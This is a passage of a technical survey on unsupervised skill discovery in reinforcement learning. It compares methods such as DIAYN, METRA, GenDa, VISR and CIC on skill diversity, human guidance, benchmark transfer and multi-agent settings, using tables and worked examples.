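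This happens because the policy takes the robot's absolute position as input. In training the robot always started from the same point, so the policy learned how to walk north from there, and the same skill produced a different path when the robot started a few metres away. A policy can have this fault and still achieve good coverage during training. GenDa gives the policy a compressed version of the state that leaves out whatever φ already contains, which is mostly position, so the policy has to rely on the state of the robot's body and the skill.

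GenDa's other change concerns old experience. METRA and CSF store each episode with the skill that produced it and reuse it many times. But φ keeps changing, so an episode recorded as "north" may later point east. GenDa therefore relabels each stored episode with the direction in which it went according to the current φ:

z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) / ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖

Labels that follow φ could all drift towards one direction, so GenDa adds a contrastive term that spreads them out. This combines METRA's constraint with a loss from the mutual-information methods. Relabelling let the agent learn more from each stored step, whereas the earlier methods became unstable when Park, Oh and colleagues raised the number of updates per step. GenDa's humanoid reached 73 percent of goals from the centre after 2 million steps, while METRA's reached 52 percent after 10 million.

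METRA and CSF are still far from working on every body. On the dog, which has 226 state dimensions and 38 motor commands compared with the humanoid's 70 and 21, neither method learned skills that a controller could use. GenDa did, so the reward all three methods share can work on such a body once the training around it improves.

Fine manipulation is a harder problem because, as Park, Oh and colleagues note, rewarding temporal distance encourages large movements, while handling an object often calls for small ones. Zheng and colleagues list other untested conditions for CSF, including many objects, hidden information and randomness. METRA's original tests left out Atari games, but *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents an agent for them called Wayfarer. METRA and CSF learn skills first and train a controller afterwards, whereas Wayfarer learns its options while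 playing for points, so the task influences which skills it acquires.

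## Diversity: skills that differ in ways that do not matter

In DIAYN, any difference the discriminator can detect earns reward, and a robot with dozens of sensors can produce many differences that nobody would call a change of behaviour. METRA instead separates skills by the number of steps between the states they reach. This makes a robot travel, but some skills, such as a punch and a sidestep, differ more in style than in distance.

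### One knee is enough

Suppose an ant robot learns 50 skills and stands still in all of them. The skills differ only in the angle of one knee, which takes 50 values about one degree apart. A simulator can report joint angles without noise, so the discriminator can learn to identify the skill from this one number. Each skill then earns almost the maximum reward of 3.91 nats per step.

More joints give skills more ways to differ that do not matter. If each of the ant's eight joints had only two recognisable positions, the robot could hold 256 different poses. A body with 69 joints could hold about 6 × 10²⁰.

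DIAYN's reward even favours postures slightly, because the agent receives it at every step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a skill that becomes recognisable after 10 steps by bending a knee earns about 3,870 nats. A skill that has to walk for 100 steps before its location identifies it earns about 3,520.

In *Learning Skills Diverse in Value-Relevant Features*, Smith, Luketina and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in a trained ant. They measured how strongly each input affected the output of DIAYN's discriminator and found that it relied mostly on easily controlled features, such as joint angles.

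In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested skill learning on more complicated bodies. A simulated hand with 20 motor commands quickly learned 64 recognisable skills. Some looked natural, such as pointing or bringing thumb and forefinger together, and others would have been painful for a person. A simulated toddler with 35 motor commands had learned only 40 skills after 15,000 rounds of training, and they were extremely unnatural. The hand may have done better partly because a static hand pose can mean something, while a static toddler pose is rarely what anyone wants.

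Achiam and colleagues think the cause is fundamental. Natural movements are a tiny fraction of everything a complex body can do, and a purely information-based objective doesn't favor them. In their experience, a more powerful discriminator made matters worse, because it could pick up differences too small for a person to notice.

### What the discriminator sees

The designer can change which differences the discriminator can detect, and therefore reward, by changing its input. VIC's discriminator takes the final state as input, and DIAYN's takes one state at a time. Other options are a single change of state, s′ − s, or the whole trajectory.

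The table lists four pairs of behaviours and shows whether each kind of discriminator can tell the two apart. In every row except the one on poses, the state contains only the agent's position.

| Pair of behaviours | Final state | Single states | Single changes | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking north or south | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Going up then right, or right then up, to the same corner | No | Yes | No | Yes |
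| Walking full laps clockwise or anticlockwise | No | No | No | Yes |
| Holding one of two poses from start to finish | Yes | Yes | No | No, if it sees only changes |

The last column describes VALOR, the method that Achiam and colleagues propose. Its discriminator is a recurrent network that processes, in both directions, the sequence of ten changes between eleven equally spaced observations. These observations were about 25 steps apart in training on the robots. The spacing hides fast jitter, and using changes instead of states is meant to make the agent move. The discriminator is not given the actions, because the agent could use them to signal its label while ignoring the environment. Achiam and colleagues wanted skills such as "move in a circle" rather than "go to this spot".

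"Variational Option Discovery Algorithms" says that VALOR's discriminator cannot distinguish skills in which the robot stands still in different poses, because every change it sees is zero. This is true if the robot holds the pose from the start. But if the robot spends its first few steps bending a knee, the first of the ten changes records the movement, and the discriminator could still infer the skill's label from it.

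Achiam and colleagues also found that all three methods trained badly with a large number of skills, so they let the number K grow. Whenever the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of about 0.86, K rises to

K ← min(int(1.5 × K + 1), K_max)

The number of skills, K, would increase from 2 to 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 40 and 61, and then to its limit of 64. At each increase, the discriminator has to learn a few new labels and can already identify most of the others. Increasing K this way made training faster and more stable for VIC, DIAYN and VALOR, and an agent controlling a point on a plane learned hundreds of recognisable skills.

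Adding labels didn't consistently make the robots' skills more varied. Achiam and colleagues warn that the extra labels may only divide the same behaviours more finely, so a large number of recognisable skills is poor evidence of variety.

With 64 skills each, the three methods covered similar ranges of speed and direction on half cheetah and ant. DIAYN learned fastest, since it earns a reward at every step, but it was also the most likely to produce skills that go to a fixed state and stay there. The comparison may understate DIAYN, because all three methods used a simpler learning algorithm than soft actor-critic, and the DIAYN skills moved around less than those Eysenbach and colleagues had reported. Still, VALOR's richer input didn't eliminate trivial skills. Achiam and colleagues used it on the toddler, and they conclude that in complex environments agents encode the label "in trivial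 ways", for example by dividing up a narrow range of states.

### Hiding the joints

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy. The discriminator receives a function f of the state instead of the state itself, so the reward becomes

r = log q(z|f(s)) − log p(z)

For the ant, f(s) can be the position of the centre of mass. Since f can only discard information, I(f(S);Z) is never greater than I(S;Z). Suppose that 50 skills consist of ten walking directions combined with five knee angles. A discriminator with the full state can identify all 50, which gives 3.91 nats of mutual information. A discriminator that sees only the centre of mass can identify only the ten directions, which gives 2.30 nats. To gain the other 1.61 nats, each of the 50 skills has to move the ant to a different place.

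Eysenbach and colleagues used this restriction only in the ant's waypoint task, where it improved the result. They describe it as a way to add supervision when available, and they weren't surprised that more supervision helped.

It has since become nearly standard for the ant. DADS has no discriminator, but Sharma and colleagues also limited its prediction network to the ant's x and y coordinates. When *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) used this version of DADS for comparison, it also removed the coordinates from the inputs of the policy and the prediction network, so the prediction network had to predict the ant's movement without being given its position. Much of the evidence that these methods can produce useful navigation skills thus comes from experiments in which a person had already decided that position was what mattered.

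The restriction also reduces the variety of skills. With only the centre of mass as input, the discriminator can't distinguish a walk from a crawl along the same path, so using different gaits brings no extra reward. And the designer has to be able to write f down. Smith and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that sees through a camera. Nobody can write a formula that turns pixels into spiciness, and without one the robot might learn many ways to knock the spices off the shelf without learning to add them to the dish.

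### Learning the features from a few rewards

Smith and colleagues let the agent learn f from a few tasks with rewards. The ant experiment used three such tasks, each rewarding the ant for reaching one fixed goal. Training had two phases.

1. A network learns to predict the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there, for all three goals. The same features ψ(s) feed every prediction, and only a short description of the goal changes. A smaller network then learns to reproduce ψ(s) through a narrow layer, which squeezes out whatever the predictions don't need.
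2. The agent learns skills without rewards, as in DIAYN, but the discriminator sees only the compressed features.

The value of a state in these tasks depends mainly on how far the ant is from the goal, so the features have to contain its position, even though nobody specified this. The agent also doesn't have to solve the first tasks well, since features from a policy that acted at random produced equally good skills.

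A fixed number of skills can carry only a limited amount of information, so the choice of features matters. Sixteen equally likely skills carry at most ln 16, or 2.77 nats. If they combine four locations with four knee angles, knowing the skill gives only 1.39 nats about the location, and the other 1.39 nats are about the knee angle.

To test the skills, Smith and colleagues placed ten goals at random in a four-by-four-metre square around the ant's starting point. For each goal, they ran all 16 skills and kept the best. The ant scored 1 if it came within a metre of the goal and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average return for the two forms of mutual information.

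| What the discriminator sees | Reverse form | Forward form |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | 0.360 | 0.384 |
| Position only, chosen by hand | 0.972 | 0.947 |
| Features learned from three tasks | – | 0.954 |

Changing the input nearly triples the score here, but switching between the two forms hardly affects it. The full-state result is weaker than it looks, because an ant that never moved would be within a metre of about 20 percent of the goals. An ordinary agent trained on each goal for as many steps as it takes to try 16 skills scored 0.174.

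The learned features did about as well as the position chosen by hand, and Smith and colleagues say that their method isn't worth using when a person can already name the right features. The method is better suited to images, and they built a camera-based task in which the tip and base of a robot arm change colour depending on where the tip moves. Each of three training tasks rewarded one target colour. With the learned features, eight skills spread out over the range of colours and behaved consistently. DIAYN's skills covered less of that range than a random agent did, presumably because they differed in the arm's position and speed instead.

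### Motions and descriptions

A humanoid's position is a poor guide to whether its movements are sensible, and it would be hard to find a few rewards that capture this. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* instead uses recordings of people performing 20 short motions, such as walking, running, sidestepping and punching. Its simulated humanoid has 69 motor commands and a state of 359 numbers.

Before the robot moves at all, a network μ learns to map states to points on a sphere. States from the same recording should land close together and states from different recordings far apart, so each motion ends up with its own direction. A skill z is also a direction on this sphere, and DIAYN's reward becomes, apart from a constant,

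r = κ μ(s)ᵀz

where κ is a fixed positive number. If z is the direction of the punching motion, the robot earns most in states that resemble the recorded punch, so it learns to imitate it. If z lies between recorded directions, the same reward leads to new behaviour. The robot practises both kinds of skill in parallel, with the same policy, and starts its episodes from states in the recordings.

The recordings contained one sidestep, to the right, and punches at one fixed target. The robot learned from these to sidestep while turning by different amounts and to punch in various directions. DIAYN and METRA, which were trained without recordings, produced nothing that resembled the recorded motions. The new method followed the recorded body positions more closely than Meta-Motivo, which learns from the same recordings by adversarial imitation, on four of the five types of motion. But Meta-Motivo's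 movements were more natural on four of the five, according to a statistical measure. The new skills are all variations on single recordings, and the paper leaves combinations such as walking while punching to future work.

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to determine which differences between states matter. A set of rules turns the robot's state into a sentence, and the language model (GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments) rewrites it according to a prompt. A second model converts each description into a vector, and the distance between two states is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The rest works like METRA, with this distance in place of the number of steps. Moving between two states with the same description earns no reward.

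They tested this on a robot arm that started as far as possible from an object on a table. Across 200 random skills, the arm moved the object half a metre on average, five times as far as with the next best method. LSD, CSD and METRA also moved the object, while DIAYN and DADS didn't.

The prompt, though, already specified what to measure: the distance between the arm and the object until the object moved, and then the distance the object had travelled. A person who can write this prompt could probably write a reward for pushing the object. The language model's contribution would be clearer if the prompt did not specify what mattered.

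### Labels from people

The most flexible source of guidance is a person who watches the skills develop. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, the person watches short clips and labels each one with a type of behaviour or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and the agent earns an extra reward when its behaviour fits a relevant type. Each skill is assigned to one type in advance, so the agent can't put all its skills into the easiest type.

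Asking people to label the behavior in a clip scales better than the more usual method of asking which of two clips is better. A comparison gives information about backflips only if the clips include backflips, and such clips become rarer as the number of types of behavior grows. In a simple navigation task, skills trained on comparisons began to miss some of the desired regions once there were four, while skills trained on labels covered all of them even with 16.

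The labelling also shows that unguided practice rarely produces what people want. When the algorithm chose clips at random, only 15 percent of those from a four-legged robot and 2 percent of those from hopper fell into any relevant type, though the relevant types were narrowly defined as four benchmark tasks for each robot. Choosing clips that the network predicted would be relevant raised the share above half.

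Most of the experiments used 1,400 labels from a program that imitated a person. In the only test with real people, researchers on the project gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes and got similar skills. That test was on the navigation task, not on a robot.

*COLLIE* gets by with fewer labels because it doesn't train a network on them. It starts from METRA, whose network φ places states close together if few steps separate them. States a few steps apart are usually about equally desirable, so one label can also serve for the states around it. The simulated teacher marks clips of 20 steps as bad, neutral or good. For any state s, let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the distances in φ to the nearest bad, neutral and good state. The algorithm then computes a weight

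w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

and multiplies METRA's reward by it:

r = w(s) (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

For example, a state with distances of 3, 2 and 0 has a weight of 1.80, while one with distances of 0, 2 and 3 has a weight of 0.20. The agent therefore earns nine times as much reward for the same step in the good region. The weight is never negative, so the agent earns little in a bad region but is not penalized for being there.

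The experiments counted the permitted squares that the skills visited and subtracted the forbidden ones they visited. For half cheetah, the squares are intervals along its track. The table shows averages over five runs with 40 labelled clips, and its last column shows the same method with a hand-written weight.

| Task | DIAYN | METRA | COLLIE | Handwritten weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, go north only | −4 | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
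| Ant, stay within a range | 4 | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid holes | 4 | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Half cheetah, don't flip over | 9 | 187 | 216 | 210 |

DIAYN scores close to zero because its ants hardly leave their starting point. METRA travels widely, so it scores well when only a few holes are off limits and very badly when most of the floor is. With 20 labels instead of 40, COLLIE's score on the first task fell to 1,036, and with 10 it fell to 801 and varied greatly between runs. Random labels near the border of the forbidden region did less harm, lowering the score to 1,084 at worst. But comparing raw states instead of using METRA's distances halved the score, so the few labels suffice only because unsupervised training has already organised the states.

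### Is guidance worth its price?

Adding guidance makes skill learning less unsupervised. The best argument for adding it is that the learning was never fully unsupervised, because someone has to choose the numbers that describe a robot, and DIAYN's skills depend heavily on that choice. Leaving position out of the ant's state, as the standard benchmark does, restricts what can count as a difference between skills, just as keeping only position would. An explicit f, or a set of labels, at least makes the restriction visible and easy to change.

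Providing three simple goals, 20 recordings or 40 labelled clips also takes far less work than writing a reward for every skill. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted to avoid rewards partly because human judgement takes a lot of effort to collect, but 20 minutes of it is little compared with millions of training steps spent learning to bend a knee.

*Diversity Is All You Need* gives another reason for skill discovery, and it counts against guidance. It is hard to know which tasks an agent should be able to learn in an unfamiliar environment, and the paper suggests that the discovered skills might help to answer this. But anyone who guides the agent has to decide part of the answer in advance. An ant that learns from position alone won't discover that it can flip onto its back, so a person who labels flips as irrelevant will never find out whether they would have been useful.

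The experiments can't settle the matter because they mostly test skills on what the guidance already specified. In the labelling study, the relevant types of behaviour were also the test tasks. COLLIE's teacher applied the same rule that defined the score, and Smith and colleagues' test goals depended on position, as did their three training goals. These results show that agents follow guidance well, but they provide little evidence about tasks that the person giving the guidance didn't foresee.

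It is also unclear whether the same supervision would be more useful elsewhere. Smith and colleagues obtained their features by training an agent on three goals, but they didn't compare their skills with that agent after further training on the new goals. Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, has no separate reward-free phase, and a designer who already has some rewards needs a reason to include one.

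The need for guidance seems to depend on the body. Unguided training produced forward running in half cheetah, which moves only in a plane. For a humanoid with 69 motor commands, no unguided method discussed here has produced a comparable range of natural movements, so it seems reasonable to supply a few recordings or labels. The fairest test would be to have one person provide the guidance and another, who hasn't seen it, choose the tasks.

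## Transfer: whether the skills help with new tasks

Whether skills help with a new task depends on how the agent uses them as well as on what they can do. There are four main ways to reuse them:

| Method | What happens when the task arrives | What the skills need to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best skill | The agent runs every skill and keeps the one with the highest reward | One skill that already solves the task |
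| Finetune | The agent trains one skill further on the new reward | A skill that is close to a solution |
| Use a high-level controller | A second policy learns which skill to run next, while the skills stay fixed | Skills that work wherever the last one ended |
| Infer the skill | A formula turns a goal or a few rewards into a value of z | A known relation between z and the reward |

DIAYN's experiments used all four in some form, and based the inference on a demonstration. Picking the best skill is practical with 50 numbered skills, but not when z is a continuous vector. With five dimensions and 11 values along each, there are 161,051 combinations to try.

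A controller can also plan instead of learning by trial and error. In *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020), a learned model of the environment predicts the outcomes of several sequences of skills. The algorithm keeps the best sequences, samples similar ones, and repeats this a few times before the agent acts. After practising one task, a simulated four-legged robot learned another faster than agents using competing methods. But its skills came partly from the first task's reward, so this is weak evidence about reward-free practice.

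### Calculating the skill from a few rewards

Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, argue that the best behaviour for a new task probably lies between the skills an agent has practised. Their method, VISR, finds it by regression. It assumes that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = φ(s)ᵀw

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, and w gives the value of each number for the task. The total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a is then a weighted sum too:

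Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)ᵀw

The successor features ψ(s,a) are the discounted sum of the features φ the agent will encounter if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Contrastive successor features apply the same idea to changes in φ. An agent can learn ψ without any reward. For a new task, it then only needs to estimate the reward weights w, which it can do from a few observed rewards.

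Finding suitable features automatically was an open problem before VISR. Hansen and colleagues take them from the discriminator. They give φ(s) and z a length of 1 and choose a discriminator for which log q(z|s) equals φ(s)ᵀz plus a constant. The intrinsic reward for skill z then has the same form as the reward for a task with weights w = z, so practising the skill also trains the agent for that task.

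For example, suppose there are two features, and the agent gets a reward of 3 in state A, where φ = (1, 0), and 4 in state B, where φ = (0, 1). Regression gives w = (3, 4), which becomes z = (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. In state C, where φ = (0.6, 0.8), the predicted reward is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, the highest possible for any state under these weights. An agent following the chosen skill therefore heads for states like C, although it has never received a reward there. If ψ is (2, 1) for going left and (1, 3) for going right, the two actions are worth 10 and 15, so the agent goes right.

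The method fails if the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. If C gives no reward, for example, the best fit to all three rewards becomes w = (1.5, 2), which is half as long as before but points in the same direction. The skill is still (0.6, 0.8), so the agent keeps going to C. No weights can give A and B positive rewards and C zero reward, because C's features are a blend of theirs.

VISR also compares several skills close to the inferred one and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. This can make up for a skill the agent learned badly, but not for a reward the features can't express.

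Hansen and colleagues tested VISR on 57 Atari games. The agent trained for 250 million steps without rewards, then for 100,000 steps with rewards. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a human player.

| Method | Median score | Mean score | Games at human level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN with 50 skills | −2.5 | −24 | 0 |
| DIAYN with 5 skills | 1.6 | 17 | 6 |
| VISR with random features | 3.6 | 40 | 10 |
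| VISR | 9.0 | 109 | 12 |

The learned features clearly help, but a few games account for most of VISR's mean score. In the median game, VISR scores less than a tenth of what a human does.

Hansen and colleagues also tested how much inference helps. They ran a trained agent for up to 50 episodes with random skill vectors, then either kept the vector with the highest score or fitted w to all the rewards by regression. With the same data, regression gave a mean score of 109 and a median of 8.99, compared with 64 and 3.45 for keeping the best vector. Regression did better in 41 games and tied in one according to the paper's main text, but did better in all but two according to a caption.

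Some of VISR's ability comes from staying alive, because its episodes ended when the game did. An agent rewarded with a small constant at every step, without access to the game score, reached a mean score of 41. VISR reached 50 before it received any task rewards, so survival may explain much of that figure, but it can't explain the rise to 109 once VISR received them. *APS* (2021) criticises VISR for inefficient exploration, a weakness it shares with DIAYN.

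### A common benchmark

Most of these papers use their own tasks and training budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark to fix this. It has three simulated robots with four tasks each:

- a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane and has to stand, walk, run and flip
- a four-legged robot that has to stand, walk, run and jump
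- a robot arm with six joints that has to reach four different positions

Each agent practises for up to two million steps without a task reward, then trains for 100,000 steps on one task. All methods use the same reinforcement learning algorithm and differ only in their intrinsic reward. A score of 100 percent means the agent does as well as one trained on the task reward for two million steps.

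Laskin, Yarats and colleagues compared eight methods. Three of them, DIAYN, SMM and APS, learn skills, and the others reward the agent for prediction errors or for reaching unfamiliar states. None came close to 100 percent on most tasks, and the skill methods did worst as a group.

Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) later reran all eight methods in *CIC*, with ten seeds per task, and ranked them by the average of the middle half of the runs, which limits the effect of outliers. DIAYN came seventh with 40 percent. APT and ProtoRL, which both reward states that are far from earlier ones, led with 65 percent each. RND, the novelty bonus based on a random network, scored 61 percent.

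The next table gives plain averages of their task scores for each robot, in percent. CIC is their own method.

| Reward during practice | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 69 | 28 | 49 | 49 |
| DIAYN | 45 | 71 | 15 | 44 |
| RND | 69 | 67 | 53 | 63 |
| APT | 73 | 78 | 45 | 65 |
| CIC | 82 | 73 | 74 | 76 |

Pretraining with DIAYN gave worse results than no pretraining on the walker and the arm. On the four-legged robot, it more than doubled the score, and it had the best result of any method on jumping.

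More practice didn't always help either. After 100,000 steps of practice, DIAYN averaged 54 percent with the walker and 28 percent with the four-legged robot. After two million, its average had fallen to 45 percent with the walker but risen to 71 percent with the four-legged robot. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues found that longer practice made no difference or worsened results in half of the cases they plotted. They consider this perhaps the biggest drawback of the methods they tested.

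They suspect that DIAYN does badly because it has too few skills (16 in the benchmark) and because episodes have a fixed length. Since a fall doesn't end the episode, the robot is less likely to learn to stay upright, and the easiest skills to recognise are different ways of lying on the ground.

Laskin, Liu and colleagues tested the second point with two versions of hopper, the one-legged robot. In the version that ends when the robot falls, DIAYN scored well on the task reward, but an agent that earned 1 point per step scored even better. In the version with a fixed length, both scored almost nothing, while an agent rewarded for prediction errors made some progress. So some of DIAYN's early success with hopper probably came from the rule for ending episodes. But that rule can't explain the whole pattern, because the four-legged robot's episodes also have a fixed length. One difference is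 that the four-legged robot learns little in 100,000 steps without practice, so even imperfect skills can help it.

The benchmark tests only one kind of reuse. A skill method gets 4,000 steps, or four episodes, to choose a skill, and then finetunes that skill and ignores the rest. Having varied skills helps little here, though it might help a controller. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues acknowledge that skill methods may need better ways of finetuning.

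### Contrastive intrinsic control

CIC, short for contrastive intrinsic control, was a reply to these results. Laskin, Liu and colleagues argue that mutual information is a sound objective but that earlier methods estimated it badly. They use the forward form, which contains the entropy of the states, and a skill vector with 64 dimensions. Training has two parts:

1. One network maps each step, from s to s′, to a vector, and another does the same for each skill. Given a skill, they learn to pick out the step it produced from a batch of other steps.
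2. The agent earns a reward for steps whose vectors are far from their nearest neighbours among earlier steps. The reward is the average logarithm of these distances.

CIC scored 77 percent over the middle half of runs, compared with 65 percent for APT and ProtoRL. APS, the best of the older skill methods, scored 43 percent. CIC's advantage came from the walker and the arm. On the four-legged robot, it did slightly worse than APT and about as well as DIAYN.

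CIC works well on the benchmark, but its success is only weak evidence for rewarding recognisable skills. The reward for a step is the same whichever skill is running, so the agent gains nothing directly by making its skills differ. When Laskin, Liu and colleagues added the discriminator's output to the reward, the average score for the two walking robots fell from 0.78 to 0.62. The policy still collapsed without contrastive training, which seems to help by giving the agent a good measure of which steps are alike.

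The choice of skill had a large effect on the score before finetuning, so the skills did differ somewhat. To choose one in only 4,000 steps, Laskin, Liu and colleagues set all 64 numbers that define a skill to the same value and tried values from 0 to 1. This searches only one line through a 64-dimensional space, so they may have missed better skills.

### Comparisons since 2022

These rankings are now several years old. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports nearly optimal scores on the image-based version of the benchmark, using an agent that learns a model of its environment. It also points out that practice and testing take place in almost the same environment, which makes the benchmark easier for model-learning agents. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a changed environment.

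Later researchers have tested transfer in different ways. In 2025, Cho and colleagues tested AMPED in the older format, with reward-free practice followed by finetuning. In 2026, Park, Oh and colleagues compared GenDa with METRA and CSF by freezing the skills and training a controller. They included DIAYN and CIC only in the tests of coverage, where GenDa did best in every environment. Success rates with a controller aren't comparable with finetuning scores, so we can't tell from these results whether METRA would beat CIC on the older benchmark.

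### What the theory guarantees

The benchmark can't show whether mutual information is a good objective in principle, because a poor score may result from the training instead. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine avoid this problem by assuming that an algorithm maximizes mutual information perfectly. They prove one result against using the skills directly and another for using them as a starting point.

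Take an agent with three rooms and three buttons. Each press sends it to a random room, and the probabilities depend only on the button:

| Button | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Mutual information is highest, at 0.62 nats, when the skills are "always press A" and "always press B", each chosen with probability 1/2. Adding "always press C" and choosing the three equally often would lower it to 0.43 nats, because C leads to the same rooms as the other two and is hard to recognise.

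Suppose a task gives 1 point per visit to room 3. Always pressing C earns 0.2 points per step, but each skill earns only 0.1. A controller that switches between the two skills can't do better, because it never presses C. Each skill is the best policy for some reward, but together they don't include the best policy for every reward.

The problem gets worse in larger environments because the maximum number of distinct skills grows linearly with the number of states, while the number of policies that are optimal for some reward can grow exponentially. With ten states and three actions, there can be up to 59,049 such policies but at most ten distinct skills. Letting the discriminator see actions doesn't solve this. In a three-state example by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, the skills included only three of the six optimal policies, whether or not the discriminator saw actions.

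The positive result concerns an agent that starts with one distribution over states, ρ, and changes it to another, ρ*, once it knows the reward. The cost of adapting is

regret + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

Regret is how much less reward the agent gets after adapting than the best policy would get. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent had to change to adapt. The agent picks ρ* to minimize the sum of the two terms, and an adversary picks the reward to maximize it.

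The agent can reduce its regret to zero by moving to the best policy, so the sum of its regret and the distance it moves never has to exceed the distance to that policy. The adversary can choose a reward for which no other option gives a lower total. The worst-case total is therefore the distance from the start to the furthest policy, and the best start minimizes this distance. By a theorem of information theory, that start is the average state distribution of the skills that maximize mutual information, so pushing the skills apart moves their average towards the policies that are hardest to reach.

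In the example, the possible starts compare as follows:

| Starting behaviour | Distance to the furthest policy, in nats |
|---|---|
| Press A or B with equal probability | 0.62 |
| Press A, B or C with equal probability | 0.63 |
| Always press C | 0.66 |
| Always press A | Infinite |

The average of the two skills is narrowly the best start when each start is judged against its worst possible reward. But someone who expected most tasks to reward visits to room 3 would do better to start with C.

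The result also assumes a very powerful form of adaptation, in which the agent changes its distribution over states directly. A real agent has to explore and work out which changes to its network would produce the new distribution. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine describe this model of adaptation as idealized and suggest designing skills for more realistic kinds.

The theorem doesn't justify the benchmark's procedure either. The best start is the average over all the skills, which means running a skill drawn at random, but the benchmark finetunes the single best skill. In the example, that skill would be A or B, and the distance from either one to the other is infinite. This matters less if the choice of skill already reflects the new reward, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

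### New starting points, surroundings and physics

The theory and the benchmark both assume that only the reward changes. The tests of GenDa dropped that assumption by using random starting positions, and METRA and CSF did badly in them. Park, Oh and colleagues also put the robots in two mazes. They trained the controller with random starts and goals, then tested it on a fixed, difficult pair of start and goal. The table gives success rates for robots that receive their state directly.

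| Robot | Maze | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Easy | 34% | 19% | 78% |
| Humanoid | Hard | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Four-legged robot | Easy | 14% | 2% | 33% |
| Four-legged robot | Hard | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Dog | Easy | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Dog | Hard | 0% | 0% | 35% |

These are averages over only four runs, and some results vary widely between runs. CSF's 34 percent, for example, has a standard deviation of 40 points. But the gap in the hard maze is large for all three robots.

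GenDa's policy works in more places because it receives a compressed state that mostly leaves out position. An encoder turns the state s into a code ℓ, and training maximizes

I(ℓ;s) − I(ℓ;φ(s))

A second network reconstructs the state from ℓ and φ(s) together, so ℓ only has to carry what φ(s) leaves out.

An experiment with camera images tests this component separately. Park, Oh and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on a coloured floor, then changed the colours. The figures are the number of floor squares the robot visited using the skills.

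| Floor | With the encoder | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 331 | 335 |
| Single colours | 268 | 137 |
| New colour gradients | 206 | 78 |

The encoder makes no difference to coverage on the original floor, but on the new gradients the robot keeps 62 percent of its coverage with the encoder and 23 percent without it. Coverage during practice is therefore a poor guide to transfer, even though most papers on skill discovery report it.

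Longer practice improved some kinds of transfer but not others. When Park, Oh and colleagues increased GenDa's practice with the humanoid from 2 to 10 million steps, success in the hard maze rose from 14 to 41 percent. With random starts in the open, success fell from 77 to 68 percent, well within the variation between runs. The encoder relies on a φ that captures position, so it may not help methods such as DIAYN that don't learn such a φ.

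None of these tests changed the robot's body or the physics. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* tested its agent on a benchmark with perturbed environments, and reward-free practice still helped. But that agent also learned a model of its environment, so the result doesn't show that skills alone would transfer.

Changed physics is a particular problem for successor features, because ψ depends on where each action leads. In the earlier two-feature example, going right was worth 15 and going left 10. If ice on the right-hand path changes ψ there from (1, 3) to (1, 1), going right is worth only 7. The weights w are still correct, but the agent will keep going right until it has learned the new ψ.

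Picking the best skill avoids this problem, since the agent tries each skill under the new conditions. The A1 robot that Grillotti and colleagues trained coped with leg damage this way, so a varied set of skills can be useful even when the task stays the same.

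## Teams: discriminators for the group and for each member

Skill discovery gets harder when several agents learn together, because the number of skill combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has ten skills, three agents have 1,000 combinations and six have a million. Most combinations are probably useless, such as three footballers all guarding the same goalpost.

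*Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes two simple ways to train a team. In joint learning, one policy controls every agent, which becomes unmanageable as the team grows. In independent learning, each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment, so the environment changes whenever they learn. Each agent also tends to see only part of the state. The usual compromise is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's actions, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

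A changing environment is a particular problem for skills. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the states a skill leads to depend on the partner's policy as well as the agent's own. A change in a teammate's policy can therefore make a skill harder to recognise.

### Two robots and a box

Suppose robots A and B share a square room with a heavy box in the middle. The box slides only if both robots push on the same side. DIAYN extends to this room in two obvious ways. With a joint discriminator, both robots receive the same label, one of four, and the discriminator's input is the state of the whole room. With separate discriminators, each robot draws its own label from four, and its discriminator's input is only that robot's position. The table gives the reward per step in nats once the robots are in place, assuming perfect discriminators.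 The maximum is ln 4, or 1.39.

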